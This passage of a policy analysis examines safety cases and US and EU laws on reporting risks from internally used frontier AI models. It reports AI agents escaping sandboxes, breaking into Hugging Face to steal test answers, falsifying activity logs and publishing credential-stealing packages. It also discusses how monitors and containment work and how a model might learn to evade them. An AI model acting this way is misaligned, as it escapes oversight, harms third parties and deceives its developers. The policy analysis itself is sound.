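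### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses an earlier stage, training itself. It proposes that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings surprises that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

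The guidelines followed a week in which an OpenAI agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

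The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical part of the guidelines under three headings:

- **Alignment.** Developers would check training tasks for loopholes, penalise models that exploit them, and track whether models recognise tests. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its thoughts from monitors.
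- **Containment.** Developers would have partly trained models attack the sandbox, to find gaps before a later model does.
- **Monitoring.** A live system would look for misaligned actions and alert someone on call. Developers would keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody could alter.

Another recommendation bears directly on research automation. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, notes that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including any data it generated and any grading it did of other models' work, so that they can undo the effects. A company that kept such records would know much about how its models were shaping their successors.

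The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal or external deployment that follows. A safety case for training would address whether the model might escape or learn bad habits during the run, but it would not have to cover what 200 researchers might do with the finished model or what the model might do on their computers.

The readers OpenAI named all work for the company. According to IT之家, they include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run. The research leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management did not hold them all. He lists public disclosure among the steps that follow an investigation into misaligned behaviour, so the public might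 learn nothing about a run that seemed to go well.

By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases and requiring one safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines internal deployment as employees using models for practical work. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This gives the board a role, as thezvi wanted, but outsiders still don't get the documents.

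Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, then proposed a shared industry standard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, explains that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce this and what part governments would play.

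OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Ball and Ramakrishnan had found a similar problem with compute thresholds after o1 appeared, so a company might again pass a dangerous level without a change in perplexity revealing it.

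### Persuasion, redaction and help for attackers

A company writes its own safety case, often when it already wants to go ahead, and it can choose flattering tests and omit awkward results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds significant limitations in AI alignment researchers' safety cases when judged against established practice in safety assurance. A company can also mislead readers unintentionally. OpenAI found failures in its long-horizon model that its earlier tests had missed, so even an honest safety case written before internal use would probably have left them out.

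Publication is a partial remedy because it lets critics challenge each step of a company's written argument. OpenAI's guidelines also provide for dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Including these in a published safety case would make it much harder for a company to write the case as an advertisement.

But dissent depends on employees feeling free to disagree. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. They dispute this, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

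Outside assessors are less exposed to that pressure. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations to examine models during training and internal use, as a complement to its safety cases. Apollo's team will test four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
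- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

A safety case for an internal model could well rest on the same four claims, and an independent assessment of them would be more valuable than the company's own.

Redaction can defeat the purpose of publishing a safety case. In the example above, a company might remove the number of tests, the monitor's success rate and the description of the cluster as confidential, leaving readers with three assertions and no way to judge them. This is a realistic worry. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR reported that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from an earlier pilot. Anthropic also removed much of METR's best evidence on the speed of its research.

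Apollo's agreement with OpenAI reduces the damage from redactions but does not eliminate it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A law could apply similar terms to every published safety case and require developers to give the full version to an evaluator or a government agency. The Institute for Progress takes roughly this view of disclosure in general, preferring publication but reserving particularly sensitive information for the government.

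A detailed safety case might also help attackers, a risk METR had acknowledged for security disclosures in general. A misaligned model that read the case could learn what its monitor looks for. Ball and Kokotajlo's comparison with open-source code is only partly reassuring, because publishing a flaw makes a system safer only if somebody repairs it before an attacker uses it.

But most readers do not need the details that an attacker would want. The company in the example could publish that its monitor caught all 300 sabotage attempts, and how staff chose them, without revealing how the monitor works. It could describe a gap in the sandbox after closing it. If a safeguard would fail once outsiders knew roughly how it worked, the company should tell its evaluator, because its own models may already have much more information about that safeguard than the public does.

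## What became law in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers models that a company uses only internally, and does so much more explicitly than the outline Anthropic published that July. The public sees only the company's general rules for those models, while a state office receives the rest in confidence. The law does not require developers to publish model specifications or safety cases. New York adopted much of California's wording in its RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model that never reaches the European market.

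### Internal use in SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started training such a model and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company with nothing on sale, such as Safe Superintelligence, would therefore be exempt from most of the duties, however much it spent on research and however capable its model was.

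Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, so a company does not deploy a model by giving it to its own engineers. This definition removes the ambiguity in Anthropic's outline. Legislators added separate wording where they wanted a duty to cover internal use.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Among other things, the framework has to describe how the company:

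- reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally"
- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The law does not define "extensively", so a company that gave a new model to 50 researchers for a month might claim it did not yet have to review anything. The duty to manage risk from internal use applies even when that use is not extensive. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so outsiders could notice if it weakened the internal rules.

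A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In its *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, the Institute for Law & AI objects that a developer can limit what officials learn by assessing internal risks less thoroughly. The developer's framework partly guards against this, because the developer must carry out any assessment it promises there, but it writes the framework itself and can promise very little.

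| What the developer produces | When it is due | Does it cover internal models? | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Always in place; reviewed at least once a year | Yes, in general terms | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report, which can be a system card | At or before release | No | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Yes | Emergency services staff who need to know |
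| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Yes | The emergency services office, which can pass it to other officials; the public gets anonymised annual totals |

Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (August 2025) lists a subdivision of the bill on publishing assessments of internal use, but the final law makes the summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests. Legislators explained that the summaries might contain information that could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to redact some details, but SB 53 already lets developers redact the documents they publish, and the same procedure could have applied to the summaries.

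The emergency services office and the attorney general can send incident reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not authorise either to share the summaries. If a summary revealed a threat to national security, the office that held it might have no clear authority to tell the federal government.

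None of these documents has to state how much of a company's research is done by AI systems. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model must contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A model doing nearly all of its developer's research as instructed would not count as a catastrophic risk under this definition, although a careful assessment of loss-of-control risk might mention it.

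The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company it covers. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who uses an internal model every day and notices something alarming would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not include government audits, and Ball had called whistleblower protection essential to a scheme without them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and later removed it.

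### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

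Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states have the same requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the same definition of catastrophic risk. New Yorkers will therefore be able to read a company's general rules for internal use, but will get a report on a particular model only when the company releases it. Like California, New York requires two reporting channels, one for critical safety incidents and the other presumably for confidential summaries like California's. Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved.

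New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter, at 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Reports go to the Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law and can write rules. Those rules might help with internal models, for example by explaining what counts as deceiving a developer, but they probably could not remove a requirement that the legislature wrote into the definition of an incident.

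CSIS found that New York's RAISE Act, unlike California's law and most of the other rules it compared, has no whistleblower protections. Illinois's SB 315 closely resembles both laws but goes further on audits by requiring outside evaluation.

### The AI Act and models kept off the market

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which are roughly frontier models. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can show that they comply, and OpenAI has signed it. Providers publish their safety frameworks, sometimes only in summary, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. CSIS found that the EU's rules address a broader range of models, risks and harms than any American state law.

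The Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider has placed on the EU market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI calls the Act's application to models in development or purely internal use "less certain". On a literal reading, a company that trains a model for its own researchers and never offers it to anyone in Europe has no obligations to the AI Office, because it has not placed the model on the market. The AI Futures Project read the Code in much the same way.

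There are two main arguments for a broader reading. First, some legal authors think a provider must comply from the start of development if it intends to sell the model in the EU, although the authorities can enforce the rules only after launch. This would cover the months of internal use before a product's release, but not a model that the company never intends to sell.

The other argument is based on purpose, because European courts interpret a provision in light of its objectives and context as well as its wording, and the Code asks for the same approach. Incident reporting is meant to tell regulators about dangerous models, and a model can be dangerous before it is sold. The Institute would therefore like reporting to cover a purely internal model whose actions have a foreseeable and substantial impact in the EU. But it concedes that the Act may not support a reading that broad, and for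 a model never meant for sale, the literal reading seems stronger. A court might disagree, but a company deciding whether to report has an incentive to prefer the reading that requires less.

This dispute concerns the Act's rules for models. The Act's separate rules for AI systems, on which Stix and colleagues partly relied, have exemptions for scientific research, so a model that a developer uses only for AI research could fall outside both sets of rules.

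### What developers have published to comply

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to the announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also describes how the company ranks models by capability, protects their weights and responds to incidents. The announcement does not mention internal use, although internal use matters most for the risks of sabotage and loss of control.

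Anthropic publishes its risk reports, including the August 2026 account of an unreleased model, under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, not under the framework that SB 53 requires. The public has therefore learned more about Anthropic's internal models from the company's voluntary disclosures than from those SB 53 requires. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its legal framework, so Anthropic could probably stop the voluntary reports without breaking the law.

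The public frameworks of OpenAI and Meta also mention internal models, but they set out rules and criteria, not findings. The findings are in confidential summaries, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has filed one or how much it wrote. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August 2026, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The state could partly clarify this by publishing which companies had filed summaries and when, without revealing their contents.

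### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of agents built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable internal model "not intended for public release". Researchers had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents were involved in the wider incident, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

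Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July.

In California, whether OpenAI had to report the attack depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. The law requires a report of:

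- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

Nobody was hurt, so only the provision on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (July 2026) examined each of its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by evading its restrictions, but no public evidence yet showed that the agents had tried to hide this. The condition about testing was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to provoke deception. The hardest condition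 to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, because the actual damage was small and far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research reported on the attack and found that some agents had falsified records of their activity. There is also a reasonable argument for catastrophic risk, since SB 53's definition lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one kind of conduct, and these agents had carried one out against a real company. But one successful intrusion does not prove that a model could do a billion dollars of damage.

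Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is the office's view, not a court ruling, and Snow testified before METR and Redwood published their findings. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. If OpenAI broke its own safety framework, it violated SB 53 whether or not the attack was reportable.

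SB 53 also requires reports only about models above its computing threshold, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it is unclear from public information whether the internal model exceeded it. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that compute thresholds would miss capable models.

If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it, so until 5 August at the latest. It would have had to give the date, its reasons for thinking the incident qualified, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. It would not have had to explain how secure the sandbox was or whether there had been earlier warnings, although OpenAI later acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The public would have received nothing directly. OpenAI's voluntary announcement on 21 July gave the public more information, and sooner, than the law could have that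 summer.

New York's law was not yet in force. It uses the same definition of an incident, so it would be similarly unclear whether a developer had to report a similar attack in 2027. If the attack did qualify, a developer that discovered it on 21 July would have until 24 July to tell the Department of Financial Services. This shorter deadline helps only if the developer accepts that the attack qualifies.

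OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks it was far from clear that OpenAI had to. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines that vary with severity. But legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, before they added rules on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property could plausibly describe the attack, and property here seems to mean physical objects.

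The Commission's guidelines avoid this problem by treating a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident. The Code also requires a report when a signatory's model directly or indirectly leads to such a breach. Neither document is binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests the model can be the attacker as well as the target.

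The internal model was behind most of the intrusion but was not for sale, so on the narrow reading it was not on the European market and could not have created a duty to report. But OpenAI had publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, after the incident began and before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The Institute argues that Sol's part in the attack brought the incident under the Act, and that OpenAI therefore had to report relevant information about the internal model too. If OpenAI had tested the internal model alone, it might have had no duty to tell the AI Office about the same attack.

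Other incidents suggest that the AI Office cannot rely on companies to report every case. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI may have been honestly unsure what the law required, but these cases make its report on Hugging Face look more like a choice than proof that the reporting duty works.

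### Proposals to amend SB 53

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated. In September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order asking for recommended changes to SB 53, including a new definition of a critical safety incident (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

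In response to the order, the Institute for Law & AI proposed that developers report events such as a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or the theft of unreleased weights, even if no one is harmed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, even those still in training or below the computing threshold. Both the Hugging Face attack and the long-horizon model's escape from its sandbox would clearly qualify.

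The Institute also wants developers to report near misses, which could produce a very large number of reports. Anthropic's monitor blocked thousands of its agents' decisions in August. Most were probably trivial, and a rule would need a way to separate them from the few that officials should read. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping reports light and letting companies combine and anonymise some of them.

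The Institute's most important proposal on internal use is to replace the confidential summaries with quarterly risk reports that have required contents, including internal deployment and automated AI research. Developers would also have to update the state within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the last reported level. A company could no longer leave officials uninformed by choosing not to assess a risk. The reports would still go to the state, which could publish anonymised findings.

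The state's own recommendations, which the Legislature would still have to enact, came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, compulsory safety standards, and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Under them, the state could order the emergency shutdown of a model and cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. Developers would also have to be open about automated AI research, which SB 53 does not specifically require. Two recently signed laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, should help supply the testers by setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors.

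The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the original law as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. This approach relies on companies to design their own precautions and on the government to check them. Ball was one of the report's advisers. The report also concludes that California must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents and must prepare for fully automated AI research. The Hugging Face attack supports the point about incidents, because it was the most revealing event of the law's first year and, in the state's view, the law did not require a report on it.

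SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish annual, anonymised reports on critical safety incidents, starting on 1 January 2027. If the office keeps to Snow's interpretation, the first report will leave out the Hugging Face attack. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers by the same date. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and several bills in Congress would override state rules of this kind.

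## Federal bills and voluntary measures of 2026

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would override much of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and put national disclosure rules in their place. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The L.A. Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal regulation of AI yet proposed.

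The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and would have required them to hire licensed auditors every six months. It would also have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models. The audit requirement and this ban would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

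The draft also dealt with education, jobs and cybersecurity, so as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors therefore split it up. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, and the three-year limit on overriding state law disappeared.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Two higher tiers depend on the revenue and AI spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

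- A **large** frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A **very large** one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

Companies in higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower tiers. The revenue threshold for a large developer is much lower than SB 53's $500 million a year, but a company with nothing on sale, such as Safe Superintelligence, would still fall outside that tier. It would also have no release to report on, so its main duty would be to report incidents.

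A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that automated research would let companies train strong models with less computing power. If a company trained its best internal model with only half the threshold amount, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### Decisions to use a model internally

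As in SB 53, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party other than outside testers. The transparency report, which describes a model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments, is due at deployment, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would have to explain how the company uses its risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to "internally utilize" it. SB 53 requires a review only before a company uses a model "extensively" internally. The FRONTIER Act omits that word, so a company could not skip the review on the grounds that only 50 researchers would have access to the model. The public would learn how the company makes such decisions, but not what it had decided about any particular model.

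Large developers would also, at least every three months, send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of "an assessment of catastrophic risks arising from internal use". This is slightly stronger than SB 53, which requires a summary of "any" such assessment, so a company that has made no assessment can send nothing. A developer that wanted a different schedule would need the Under Secretary's agreement. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the summaries. The bill does not list what a summary must contain, so a company could leave out how much of its research is done by AI systems.

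Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. It would assess whether the company's precautions are adequate, and the bill expressly extends this assessment to risks from internal use. The verifier would report at least every six months. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which would give the public its best chance of reading an outsider's opinion on internal models.

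The verifier assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could be lenient for a research model, because a company might claim enormous benefits from faster progress in AI and medicine. The bill has no method for weighing such claimed benefits against, say, a 1 per cent chance of losing control.

| Document | Who must produce it | Does it cover internal models? | What the public sees | What only government sees |
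|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yes, in general terms | The framework, with redactions | The redacted passages |
| Yearly audit of compliance with the framework | Large developers | Yes, where the framework does | A summary and a redacted report | Possibly the redacted passages |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | No | The report, with redactions | The redacted passages; the whole report while a deployment is confidential |
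| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Yes | Nothing | The summary |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Yes | Nothing | The report |
| Verifier's assessment | Very large developers | Yes | A summary and a redacted report | The full report |

Verifiers would have to send a supplementary report within seven days of finding that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, for example because a model had gained a new ability. These reports would go to the government and the company, but the bill does not require anyone to publish them, so the public might not learn of the finding for months.

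### Incidents and emergency orders

A frontier developer of any size would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the June draft allowed 15 days and that three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm.

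Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act counts loss of control over a model even if it causes no death or injury. The Hugging Face attack would therefore very probably have qualified if the models involved exceeded the computing threshold. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July and would have had to report it by 24 July. The long-horizon model's escape from its sandbox is a harder case because the bill does not define loss of control, and OpenAI might have argued that an hour spent getting round a restriction fell short of it.

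Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the Hugging Face attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a press release from Representative Lori Trahan's office. The bill would keep incident reports confidential, though. From 2028 the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president an annual report with anonymised totals, but would not have to publish it.

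A company that failed to meet its reporting duties could pay a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A large developer that sent its summary 30 days late could therefore face up to $30 million. SB 53 has the same maximum per violation but does not count each day separately.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the danger continued. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary could act without first persuading a judge and defend a final order in court afterwards, whereas the draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October would require the department to persuade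 a judge first.

An order would normally also cover later models that the company trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. This is a sensible response to research automation, but the order might not cover a successor if the suspended model designed the successor's training method without supplying training data.

The Secretary would have to publish redacted final orders, which might reveal an internal model that nobody outside the company had heard of. Provisional orders would go only to the company and Congress, so if the company fixed the problem and the Secretary let the order lapse, the public might never find out.

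### What "when unprompted" leaves out

Unlike the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the shorter *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) specifically addresses the automation of AI research. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, drafted the U.S. House bill in June. The Commerce Department would decide which models it covers, using capability or other thresholds, and their developers would have seven days to report certain discoveries. This duty applies whether or not anyone has deployed the model, so it covers internal use even though the bill never mentions it.

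One reportable discovery is evidence that a covered model, "when unprompted", has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research and development. This evidence is reportable only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that it could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

The bill does not define "unprompted". Staff almost always give a research model a prompt, even if it is only a sentence describing a goal. If a researcher asks a model to find a cheaper way to train its successor and it succeeds, the model has accelerated AI research, but somebody prompted it to. If such a request counts as a prompt, the clause would apply only to a model that took up this work by itself, for example if staff asked it to fix a bug and it went on to redesign the training run.

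Most of the research automation that companies have disclosed would then be exempt. OpenAI gave its long-horizon model the NanoGPT speedrun as a task, so the improvement it found would not count. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent measures work that Claude completes from a general instruction, which is still a prompt. A company could have AI run nearly all its experiments without having to report anything, as long as staff assigned the work.

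On a looser reading, "unprompted" could mean without detailed guidance, so a model that turned one sentence into a month of successful experiments would qualify. Or the drafters may have wanted to spare companies from reporting every result on a research benchmark. But they could have written an explicit exemption for that, as they did in another clause, on models that evade oversight, for behaviour that a company deliberately elicits in a test. A company deciding whether to report would have an incentive to choose the strict reading.

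Deleting "when unprompted" would make the clause cover ordinary research use. Every leading developer would probably have to report soon after the law took effect, since their models already speed up research. Reporting would hardly burden them, and it would give officials a baseline for judging later changes.

The clause on evading oversight is much more useful. It covers a model that tries to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access. The long-horizon model did this during an evaluation that OpenAI had not designed to provoke such behaviour. If the Commerce Department had designated the model, and OpenAI knew about the behaviour by 20 May, when it announced the geometry proof, it would have had to report the behaviour by 27 May.

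The public would not have seen that report, because the bill exempts all reports from disclosure. Officials could use a report to deal with a danger, but not as the basis for regulating the company or penalising it over the incident. These protections might make companies franker. Companies would have reason to report in any case, since failing to do so could cost them up to $2 million a day.

Moran also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI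 had not released.

### The executive order and the White House Accord

President Trump's executive order of mid-2026 relies on voluntary testing and gives officials 30 days to review a model before its release. A model that a company intends to keep to itself has no release date, so the review period has no starting point. The review also comes late for models that are released. For GPT-4, it would have begun after about five months of possible internal use.

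In June, Ball complained that government rules start at public release and miss important decisions about internal deployment. That complaint applies directly to an order of this kind. Making the tests mandatory, as Amodei wanted, would not by itself solve the problem, because a company could submit every product for testing and still tell officials nothing about what its own researchers were using.

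On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

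The accord could give an outside auditor some view of internal deployment, since an auditor can hardly check a company's internal controls without asking how its staff use AI. But a company could have an auditor without telling the government or the public what the auditor found, and it could limit what the auditor sees without breaking any law. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to records, systems and staff, and would require verifiers to describe any limits on their access.

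### Trading state laws for a federal rule

The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not spare laws that states have already passed. States could still protect children, regulate people who use AI, and enforce general laws such as those on fraud.

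Congress has been arguing for some time about whether to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts this history from the industry's side.

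Obernolte says developers need "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. Using its own assumptions about how quickly people adopt AI, his association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.

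These arguments are stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety. Few companies train models above the computing threshold, and none of them is a small business in the ordinary sense. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are also already very similar.

Trahan's office gave a stronger reason in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the June draft: the best state rules would become national standards. The FRONTIER Act would improve on SB 53 for internal models, mainly through its verifiers and its wider definition of an incident.

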